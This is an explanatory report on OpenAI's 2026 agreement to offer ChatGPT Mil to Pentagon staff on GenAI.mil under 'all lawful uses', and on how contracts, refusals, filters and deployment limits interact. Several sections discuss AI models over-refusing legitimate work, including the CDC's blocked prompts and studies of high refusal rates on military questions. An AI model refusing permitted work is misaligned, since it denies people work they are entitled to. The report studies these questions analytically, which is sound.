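# OpenAI's agreement to relax ChatGPT restrictions for Pentagon staff on GenAI.mil

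## The agreement, the platform and the timeline

GenAI.mil is a web portal where US Defense Department staff use commercial AI models for unclassified work. The department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, opened it in December 2025, and about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors have access. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put a version of ChatGPT on the portal. It accepted "all lawful uses" of the model for unclassified work and gave up many of the contract limits it usually sets for users. It said safeguards would remain in the model and the platform. The product, ChatGPT Mil, became available to staff on 31 August 2026.

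The contract is unpublished, and most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from two short texts. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), dated 9 February, describes "safeguards at the model and platform level" and presents them as "supporting all lawful uses". Two days later, Jeans and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI had agreed to remove many of its typical user restrictions, that some guardrails remained, and that Google and Elon Musk's company xAI had already struck similar deals. Neither text lists the removed restrictions. OpenAI also told Reuters that the deal covered only unclassified use through GenAI.mil and that any wider use would require a new or modified agreement. On 27 February, OpenAI reached a separate agreement for classified networks.

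### The portal and the data it may hold

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil in a memo of 9 December 2025. The memo opened the portal to service members, civilians and contractors for tasks such as writing documents and doing research, and told them to start using it immediately (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). The portal then held one tool, Google's Gemini for Government. Officials called Gemini the first of several models to come and offered free training (Department of War, 2025, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*). Some staff had no warning, and people in one Army office who saw the launch-day pop-up reportedly wondered whether someone had hacked their computers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

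The Air Force closed its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, that same month to make way for GenAI.mil. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Navy made the portal mandatory for generative AI work on sensitive unclassified data and gave its commands until 30 April to switch, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026).

Two terms define what staff may put into the portal. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified government information that is sensitive enough for law or government policy to require particular safeguards. Impact Level 5 (IL5) is the Defense Department's cloud security standard for its more sensitive unclassified data, and every tool on GenAI.mil has to meet it. IL5 is the highest level for unclassified data. Breaking Defense (2026) describes Impact Level 6 as the level for networks that handle secret data, and Impact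 Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

An IL5 accreditation covers where data is stored and how well the system protects it, not which requests the model will answer or what a user may lawfully do with the answers. Clearance for CUI also does not extend to every kind of sensitive record. Military Times reports that Navy guidance authorizes the portal for CUI in general but forbids users to enter personally identifiable information or protected health information.

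Most of the intended work is paperwork. OpenAI's February announcement listed summaries of policy documents, drafts of procurement and contracting material, internal reports and compliance checklists. It also listed the broader categories of "planning" and "mission support". Unclassified military work can come fairly close to operations. The department testified to Congress in May 2026 that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise in the US Southern Command's area. It said nine writers finished the order in six weeks, while a much larger staff would traditionally need six to nine months. ChatGPT was not yet on the portal, so the corps must have used another model, presumably Gemini.

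### Eligible staff and actual users

Nearly every account of the deal cites a figure of three million, which is the number of people eligible to use GenAI.mil. OpenAI blurred the difference between eligible and actual users when it announced that the platform was "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel". A week earlier, on 2 February, a Pentagon official had told the trade publication DefenseScoop that the platform had 1.1 million unique users, a count that may include people who logged in only once.

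The number of users then rose steadily. DefenseScoop (2026) reported more than 1.2 million in April 2026 and 1.5 million by mid-June (*1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). The Department of War put the figure at over 1.6 million later in June and at 1.7 million when ChatGPT Mil opened on 31 August.

Two later figures conflict. On 22 September James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, told a conference that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal. About half a million of them, or one in six of those eligible, were "power users" who seemed to use generative AI nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. A day or two later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a senior official's claim of more than two million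 users in a single week. The number of people who used the portal in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used it. Mazol may have repeated the August total, then three weeks old, or the weekly figure may count something other than distinct people. If it does count people, about two thirds of those eligible used the portal that week.

Mazol's baseline may also be too low. He said that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reports that NIPRGPT alone had 80,000 users within three months of its launch in June 2024, and 700,000 by the time it closed in December 2025. Many of GenAI.mil's early users had probably just switched from another chatbot. All the published totals cover the whole portal, so they do not show how many people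 use ChatGPT Mil.

### From prototype agreement to launch

Staff got access to the product nearly seven months after the deal was announced. The last column shows which models they could use at each point.

| Date | Event | Models open to staff on GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI wins a prototype agreement with the Defense Department | No portal yet |
| 9 December 2025 | GenAI.mil opens | Gemini |
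| 22 December 2025 | The department signs an agreement with xAI to add Grok | Gemini |
| 9 February 2026 | OpenAI and the department announce that ChatGPT will join | Gemini |
| 11 February 2026 | Reuters reports the relaxed user restrictions | Gemini |
| 31 August 2026 | ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government launch | Gemini, ChatGPT Mil, Grok |

The June 2025 award was an "other transaction agreement", a type of contract that is exempt from most ordinary federal procurement rules and that agencies often use to try out new technology. It was for developing prototypes for national security problems "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", according to the official notice reproduced by HigherGov, a database of government contracts. The award has a ceiling of $200 million, which press accounts usually give as the contract's value, but the department committed $1,999,998 at the time of the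 award, about one percent of that sum. By the end of March 2026, according to HigherGov's record, the department had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the value of the award by one dollar. The record therefore shows no payment for putting ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, which had been announced seven weeks earlier, in February.

Washington Technology's *OpenAI awarded $200M DOD prototype contract* reported OpenAI's statement that the earlier work would fall under its then-current usage policy, which barred customers from using its services to "develop or use weapons" or to injure people. In June 2025, about eight months before the GenAI.mil deal, OpenAI was therefore publicly holding the Pentagon to the same policy as its other customers.

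It is unclear how the two arrangements fit together legally. When ChatGPT Mil launched, the Department of War called it "the adoption phase of an enterprise partnership" that the two sides had set up in 2025, which suggests continuity. OpenAI had described the GenAI.mil deployment in February as building on its existing pilot program with the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which made the 2025 award. Both descriptions are consistent with either an amendment to the prototype agreement or a new contract alongside it.

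The February announcement said that Pentagon staff would get ChatGPT, but many readers thought they already had it. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* presented the partnership as a step in carrying out the department's January AI strategy and said ChatGPT "will be made available". It gave no date, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* noted the same day. Other outlets were less careful. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* used the future tense in its headline but described the portal in the text as "now deploying ChatGPT", and Air & Space Forces Magazine referred to the model's "recent addition". DefenseScoop still described ChatGPT as a planned addition in April and June, so the public argument in February over OpenAI's relaxed terms was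 about a product that staff could not yet use on GenAI.mil.

Engineering and security testing account for much of the wait. Work on a version of ChatGPT fit for CUI began only in February, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. A defense official told Nextgov that such information "cannot be on a commercial model", so the developers had to build the military version in a separate environment. A former official who had taken part in similar tests called the process "arduous". Developers have to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their differing security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask it. They then have to satisfy two agencies. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's IT, builds the environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might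 break into it or the model might get out.

OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to launch on GenAI.mil in early July, as Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in mid-June in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*. Nextgov mentions that date but gives no specific reason for the further delay of about eight weeks.

ChatGPT Mil, which opened on 31 August, offers chat, file uploads, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users set up for recurring tasks such as filling in travel forms. OpenAI says data from the portal stays inside the government environment and is not used to train its public or commercial models. At launch, ChatGPT Mil ran on 5.4 Terra, and a person familiar with the work at OpenAI told DefenseScoop that its successor, GPT-5.6 Terra, would follow soon. A model upgrade can change which requests the chatbot declines even if the contract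 stays the same.

### Grok, Gemini and the missing Claude

Sources disagree about when xAI's Grok reached the portal. Breaking Defense wrote in February that the department had added it three days before Christmas 2025, and Air & Space Forces Magazine also treated it as already on the portal. But that was the day the department signed its agreement with xAI, 22 December. In the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, officials said only that they were aiming for a first deployment in early 2026. In a January speech reported by Air University, Hegseth promised that Grok would "go live later this month". DefenseScoop still listed it as a future addition in June, and Nextgov reported no formal deployment as of the morning of 31 August. The next day, Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, a story for the Pentagon's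 news service, that the department had launched both models on 31 August.

The August date is better supported. The earlier reports seem to treat the signing of a contract as the arrival of a product, a mistake people also made about ChatGPT. Some staff may have had limited access to Grok before the formal launch.

As of late September 2026, the portal offered three families of models: Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, which the department lists as Starshield AI. Staff can choose among them for each task. One defense official told Nextgov that they preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text. The department says that having several suppliers keeps it from depending on any one. Anthropic's Claude is not on the portal. Officials had named it in December 2025 among the models that would soon follow Gemini, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and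 ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, but the plan failed when Anthropic insisted on contractual limits that the Pentagon would not accept.

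## Four kinds of limit on a chatbot's use

The contractual limits that Anthropic insisted on are one of four ways to restrict what people do with a chatbot. A supplier can also train the model to refuse certain requests, filter and monitor its use, or restrict where it runs and which tools it can use. News reports tend to call all of these "guardrails", but different people control them, and removing one usually leaves the others in place.

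The clearest public description of such limits on military systems is about Claude and comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion from government work. The order describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: the model's training, real-time safeguards, and a usage policy. It also explains what form these take on Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. OpenAI may have set up ChatGPT Mil differently.

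### Who controls each limit

A usage policy is a set of rules that the supplier writes and the customer agrees to follow. The supplier can relax it for a particular customer, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon. By January 2026, the version that the department's platform partners had accepted permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called it "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce it technologically or directly see how the department used the model. The company would probably learn of a breach only if someone in the department or at a contractor reported it. Removing a usage policy changes what the agreement allows the customer to do but does not change the software.

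A refusal occurs when the model itself declines a request. Developers produce refusals mainly through training, although an operator's instructions, given before a conversation starts, can also make them more or less frequent. The model contains no list of banned topics that an administrator could edit. According to the court, a Claude model on the department's systems does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. To change its behavior, the company has to replace it with a newly trained model. Cloud providers and the department test each new model, partly with prompts that imitate real work, before anyone uses it in operations.

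Users notice a refusal immediately, but if the model answers something it should have declined, perhaps only the person who asked will know. A version not trained to refuse a particular request will answer it even where the usage policy prohibits it.

A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, gave refusals more weight in a parallel case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped tasks requested by government users "on more than one occasion". According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block functions the department considered authorized. The two courts reached opposite legal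 conclusions, but their technical descriptions are compatible. A supplier may have no access to a model already running on a military network but still decide how to train the next version. The department can test for new refusals, but only on a sample of the requests staff will eventually make.

Filters and monitoring are programs, separate from the model, that examine prompts or answers. Some block what they detect and others only record it. Whoever runs them can adjust them or switch them off without retraining the model. On commercial Claude, they detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker form, which gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene or affect the model's behavior, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had been less specific in its March *Order Granting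 Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), writing only that Claude Gov had different safeguards from the civilian models and could, for example, analyze documents marked "Top Secret". Switching off a filter removes the block, and perhaps the record of who asked for what, but leaves the model's own refusals in place.

Deployment limits concern the network, cloud or device on which a model runs and the tools it can use. The California court did not include them in its three layers, but they can matter as much as the other limits. The supplier and the customer share control over them. The Defense Department runs its networks and decides which systems are secure enough to use there, while the supplier has to agree to provide the model. Network administrators are better placed than the supplier to notice a breach, such as a secret file on an unclassified portal.

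A model's tools determine whether it can act or only produce text. The D.C. Circuit described a possible deployment in which Claude would identify a military target, determine that the conditions for engaging it were met, and launch a strike. Claude could do this only if someone connected it to sensor data and the controls of a weapon. Removing a deployment limit can therefore make a model's answers more consequential even if the model and the contract stay the same.

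### A request to rank drone targets

A request for help prioritizing drone strike targets shows how the four limits interact. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT answered such a request by saying it "can't provide a prioritization scheme" for airstrikes against specific enemy combatants. The article quotes only one reply and does not name the model version, so it does not show how consistently ChatGPT refuses. The reply is also not direct evidence of how ChatGPT Mil behaves.

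OpenAI's usage policy is a second limit on an ordinary customer. The weapons ban in the June 2025 version would almost certainly cover picking targets for a strike.

If a Pentagon employee makes the same request of the same model under a contract that permits all lawful uses, the contract may allow it, since strikes on enemy combatants can be lawful in an armed conflict. The employee still gets a refusal, because amending the contract does not retrain the model.

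Conversely, OpenAI could supply a version that ranks targets on request while its policy still bans weapons use. A Pentagon employee who asked for a ranking would get it and put the department in breach of contract. OpenAI could complain, suspend the service or go to court if it found out, but it might never find out under an arrangement like the one for Claude Gov, where the supplier cannot see the prompts.

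| Does the usage policy prohibit the request? | Does the model refuse it? | What the employee gets | Position under the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A refusal | Prohibited, and the model also blocks it |
| No | Yes | A refusal | Permitted if lawful, but the model blocks it |
| Yes | No | A ranking | A breach that the supplier may not see |
| No | No | A ranking | Permitted if lawful |

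A filter could change the result in the last two rows. On a commercial service, it might block the prompt before it reaches the model or withhold the answer afterwards. Monitoring like Claude Gov's would score the prompt and let the answer through. Someone in the government could presumably review the score later, but the supplier could not.

The deployment limit would make the ranking less useful. Real target lists and surveillance footage are normally classified, so staff are not allowed to enter them on GenAI.mil, and none of the features announced for ChatGPT Mil connects it to a drone. An employee could still type in an invented list for an exercise, or describe real people from public sources, and a model without the refusal would rank them. If the department moved the same model to a classified network, staff could give it the real list, and it would matter much more whether the model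 still refused.

### The CDC's refused prompts

Refusals can also stop people with good reason to ask. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not describe the prompts or say whether training or a filter stopped them. They may have concerned dangerous pathogens, since Anthropic blocks Claude from helping to make biological weapons and legitimate disease research can resemble that work.

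When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The company described the issue as "almost resolved" in its correspondence with the Pentagon, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026, so the fix seems to have taken some time. The court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was dissatisfied with Anthropic's response.

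Government lawyers nevertheless cited the incident repeatedly in their briefs. It supports their side in one important respect, because a more permissive contract alone would not have made the model answer. The agency had to rely on its supplier to change the product or provide another one. That dependence is a bigger problem for a military user who needs an answer within hours. The Pentagon has also tried to address this by contract. The Intercept obtained a contract document, whose status is disputed, that calls for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates".

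The incident is weaker evidence about products built for government, because the CDC was using the commercial model. The Defense Department had been using Claude Gov since March 2025, but Anthropic and the government's central purchasing agency didn't announce a deal to offer it across all three branches until August. Part of the problem may have been that the CDC had the wrong version.

### How often models refuse military questions

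Two studies from 2026 measured refusals on military questions and got very different results. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions. US Army veterans wrote the questions without AI assistance, and the main author had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The questions had to be realistic, common and likely to trigger a refusal.

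A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". A second model then sorted the flagged replies into refusals, evasive answers and cases where the tested model lacked the information. The researchers counted blank replies separately because they presumed that filters had caused them and that a military customer could have the filters removed fairly easily. The table gives results for selected models, in percent, and omits the lack-of-information cases, which were under one percent for each model.

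| Model | Refused | Evaded | Blank | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT 4.1 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 38.0 |
| Grok 4 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 | 39.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 66.7 |

The six OpenAI models in the test were among the most restrictive, each refusing at least 87 percent of the questions. If ChatGPT Mil behaved like them, the Pentagon could have an unrestricted contract and still get very few answers to questions of this type. It helps to separate filters from refusals. Removing Claude 4.5 Sonnet's filters might have unlocked up to an eighth of the questions, but the model would still have refused about a third.

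Refusals also depend on settings. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6 percent of the questions with its reasoning mode off and 83.3 percent with it on. Extra training on military material did not necessarily reduce refusals. The researchers built their own military model from a small open OpenAI model, and it refused 96.7 percent of the questions, almost the same share as the original. They later removed many of its refusals by altering the model directly, which made it somewhat less accurate on other tasks.

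These rates don't measure the share of ordinary military requests that a model would refuse, because the veterans picked questions they expected to cause trouble. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, and high refusal rates support its argument that the armed forces need specialized ones. The 221 questions are private, although US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. Refusal rates were lower but still high on 1,500 variations written by other AI models, with GPT 5.2 refusing 80.5 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus 29.3 percent.

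*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that models refused hardly any questions about military rules. The Virginia Tech team gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. One was about what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. Most models refused no questions, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7 percent, or nine questions, for the Chinese model Qwen 3 Next 80B.

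The choice of models does not explain the gap, because OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was in both studies and refused 94.7 percent of the veterans' questions but none of the multiple-choice ones. The most likely explanation is the type of question, since a model may explain when an attack is lawful but still refuse to help with one. *ARMOR 2025* tested models on the rules, and its reviewers screened the questions for violent content so that keywords would not set off safety filters. Even so, words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to trigger a few refusals in two of the smaller models.

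Neither study covers the routine paperwork that GenAI.mil is mainly meant for, where refusals are probably rare. They also don't cover ChatGPT Mil, which opened months after both came out and runs on newer models than the ones tested.

Telling a model that a request is official may not help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (June 2026) tested four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The models refused more often when the prompt included an unverifiable claim of official authority. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (October 2026) found the same effect on real legal documents, and it was stronger than the effect of a "jailbreak" prompt, a known trick for getting around refusals that developers often train models to resist. Both papers are about criminal law. The June paper suggests that military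 users probably face the same problem, but it did not test this, and larger models may react differently.

Refusals block unlawful requests as well as legitimate ones. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most refused more than 90 percent, and the best, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, refused over 98 percent. These are older models, and the paper calls their refusals fragile. Still, the results suggest that if refusals were removed broadly, a model might answer such requests even though a contract for "all lawful uses" would not permit them.

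## What "all lawful uses" allows

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" the Pentagon's standard contract language for AI. A month later, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would support "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil. Both phrases make the law the only contractual limit on what staff may do with a model. How much that permits depends on what the law prohibits and who decides whether a particular use is legal.

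### Hegseth's January memo

The Department of War (2026) set out the policy in a six-page strategy memo. Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and named seven projects to lead this effort, including GenAI.mil. He described the portal as giving three million staff access to leading models "at all classification levels", although it has so far covered only unclassified work.

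Hegseth wrote that the department must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, or until about 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services.

Most of the memo is about speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that a model does not behave as people want it to. He also ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" to meet monthly, with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the strategy does not mention ethical use, but it also does not explicitly rescind the department's policy on human control of weapons.

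The Pentagon was already asking for such terms in fall 2025. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues noted in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that by late February 2026 its talks with Anthropic had reportedly gone on for months. The memo made these terms, previously a negotiating position, a rule for every supplier.

### The July deadline and NSPM-11

It is unclear whether the department met the July deadline. In February, the new contract language was "not yet publicly released", according to *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts. The department does not appear to have published it since, or to have said how many contracts contain it. OpenAI agreed to its GenAI.mil terms five months before the deadline, so they may differ from the standard clause.

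Claw Times, a news aggregator citing The Guardian, reported around 1 May that seven companies had agreed to "any lawful use" on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. These deals do not show whether the department also added the clause to older contracts, or to contracts for supplying another company's model through a contractor.

President Trump added a stronger requirement on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. The memorandum does not use the phrase "any lawful use". It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on for their missions, or prevent its use. Agencies must also ensure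 that no company can make material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

Unlike Hegseth's clause, which covers what the customer may do, Trump's order deals with what the supplier is able to do. A filter that OpenAI runs and can use to block prompts might fall under the order. Refusals are a harder case, because training them into a model before delivery does not interfere with a system already in use. A new version that refuses more requests could count as a material change, which the government would have to approve. It is also unclear whether troops "depend on" a chatbot they mostly use for paperwork.

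Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes these companies as ones that "wish to limit how the government uses their products". The order does not mention usage policies, but this is a natural reading, since Trump signed it little more than three months after the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic. Some details may stay secret, because the order calls for a classified annex.

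### What the clause changes

Without such a clause, the supplier's rules often apply by default. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains this in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). An agency that buys commercial software in the ordinary way starts from the supplier's standard terms, including its usage policy. It can ask for broader rights, but the supplier has to agree and often wants something in return. An "other transaction agreement" like the one OpenAI won in 2025 has no default terms, so the terms depend on what each side can negotiate.

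An "any lawful use" clause replaces the supplier's list of banned uses with the limits set by law. It would allow a Pentagon engineer to use ChatGPT to help develop a lawful munition, which OpenAI's usage policy prohibited in June 2025.

The clause gives the customer permission, but a contract would need further wording to oblige the supplier to provide a model that answers every request. An early draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, contained both kinds of wording. *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI*, by the law firm Thompson Hine, describes a licence in the draft for "any lawful Government purpose", a term the GSA left undefined. According to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the draft would also have prohibited AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses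 because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The GSA evidently did not expect the licence alone to prevent refusals. It pulled back from the broad licence in a revised draft in June, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

Hegseth's memo is less clear about refusals. Tillipman argues that his demand for models free from usage policy constraints can reasonably cover safety systems and refusals as well as contract terms. The demand does refer to models, and Hegseth made a similar point in a speech on 12 January: "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." But in the memo he mentioned only usage policies, and his one instruction to the acquisition office was about contract language. If a supplier's filter blocks a lawful request, whether the Pentagon can demand the filter's removal would depend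 on the rest of the contract.

### Law and policy

What counts as lawful can also change. OpenAI's later agreement for classified networks cites at least five rules on surveillance, policing and weapons, and the government can change some of them much more easily than others.

| Rule | What it covers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches and seizures | Only a constitutional amendment, though courts interpret it |
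| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Surveillance to gather foreign intelligence | Congress |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Use of the military to enforce domestic law | Congress |
| Executive Order 12333 | Collection by intelligence agencies | The president |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomy in weapons | The Defense Department |

A clause that refers only to "lawful" uses may not require compliance with department policy. An employee who ignored an internal directive could face discipline, but if no law prohibited the use, the supplier might have no claim for breach of contract. Whether the contract requires compliance with policy depends on the rest of its wording, which OpenAI and the Pentagon have not published for GenAI.mil.

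### The argument that the law is limit enough

According to Dorsey and colleagues, Pentagon officials argue that existing law already governs military operations and that a private company should not override it. This argument has two premises. The first is that law or policy already prohibits the uses people fear most, mainly mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control. The second is that the military follows those rules. If both are true, a supplier's own ban on those uses would be redundant.

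### Purchased data on Americans

Mass surveillance can be legal. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, explained in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) that the government may buy commercially available information about Americans from data brokers. The data can include where people go, what they search for and how they spend their money. Each record may reveal little, but a model could match the records belonging to each of millions of people and summarize each person's life. Jain said the law does not currently restrict or prohibit this.

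Nolan points out that the Defense Intelligence Agency does some of its work under the laws that govern ordinary military activity. A contract that bars using a model for work under the separate intelligence laws might therefore still let the agency use it to analyze purchased data.

GenAI.mil's unclassified status does not rule out analyzing purchased data, because data that anyone can buy is often unclassified. The Navy's ban on entering personally identifiable information would exclude many such records, but it applies only to Navy staff, and the Navy can change it. ChatGPT Mil accepts file uploads, so an employee could probably upload a purchased spreadsheet, but OpenAI has announced nothing to suggest that the tool can process millions of records at once.

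The Pentagon's general reply is that it complies with the law and its own policies. In NSPM-11, Trump also prohibited the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and told agencies to respect Americans' privacy and civil liberties. The Electronic Privacy Information Center dismissed these assurances as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The prohibition also may not cover buying and analyzing the data, which can be both authorized and lawful.

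The department's better reply is that military work is too varied and legally complex for categorical bans. For example, it might want to buy location data to find out what an enemy could learn about American troops, and a broad ban on bulk analysis could prevent that. This is a good reason to allow some analysis of purchased data, but it does not show that the law prevents other, abusive uses of such data. The claim that the law already prohibits the surveillance people fear is therefore only partly true.

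### The rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Department of Defense policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It took effect in January 2023 with the deputy secretary's approval, replacing a 2012 version. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets up a review process for some autonomous weapons.

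Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official who led its 2023 update, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). It also does not cover some systems, including cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms (AGORA, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*). Its central phrase has "lacked a clear definition", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

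The department can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered it to do so within 90 days, or by about 3 September, and then to review the text every year. The department does not appear to have published the new version, which could tighten or relax the rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* treats the update as a chance to clarify terms that people often confuse. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board may also be able to waive the directive, since it can waive rules that do not come from statute, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

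NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published in June, quotes a Defense Department official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That claim goes further than the directive does. "Appropriate levels" of judgment could mean that a person approves each strike, or that a person decides where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own target.

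Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, gave a more modest defense. He told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that work as they expect. But the law itself does not require a person to approve each strike, so this defense depends on the military's judgment and incentives. Horowitz also said Congress could make a difference by putting the human role in decisions about force into law.

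### How well the military follows its rules

The same official told NOTUS that the military operates "in full compliance with all U.S. laws and established Department policies". An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, casts doubt on the claim about policies. Pentagon officials acknowledged that AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Failing to follow a guideline is not the same as breaking the law, but it matters here because the argument relies on policy to cover what the law leaves out.

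Disagreement about what the law means may be a bigger problem than deliberate violations. Tillipman observes that the government is the first to interpret "lawful", and often the only one to do so at the moment of use. On GenAI.mil, the employee typing the request will usually be the first to decide whether it is lawful, without a lawyer present. Dorsey and colleagues worry in particular about how the current administration understands its obligations under international law.

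The department official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use lies with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility for mistakes. It also has an advantage over a supplier's ban, because a commander can discipline an employee directly and usually knows more than the supplier about what the employee was doing. But it offers less protection than a ban when the commander and the department's lawyers share a questionable reading of the law.

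### Lawful uses that a model handles badly

A legal use can still be a bad idea if the model is unreliable at it. According to Dorsey and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the military should use Claude only for what it can "reliably and responsibly do". They add that language models are known for producing errors and may not be ready for something as varied and unpredictable as war.

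The law covers part of this problem. The law of war requires attackers to take precautions to spare civilians, so a commander who relied on a model known to misidentify targets could be breaking the law. But no comparable rule applies to much of the work on GenAI.mil. An employee who asks ChatGPT to summarize a maintenance manual and passes on a wrong figure probably hasn't broken the law, even if the mistake later damages an aircraft.

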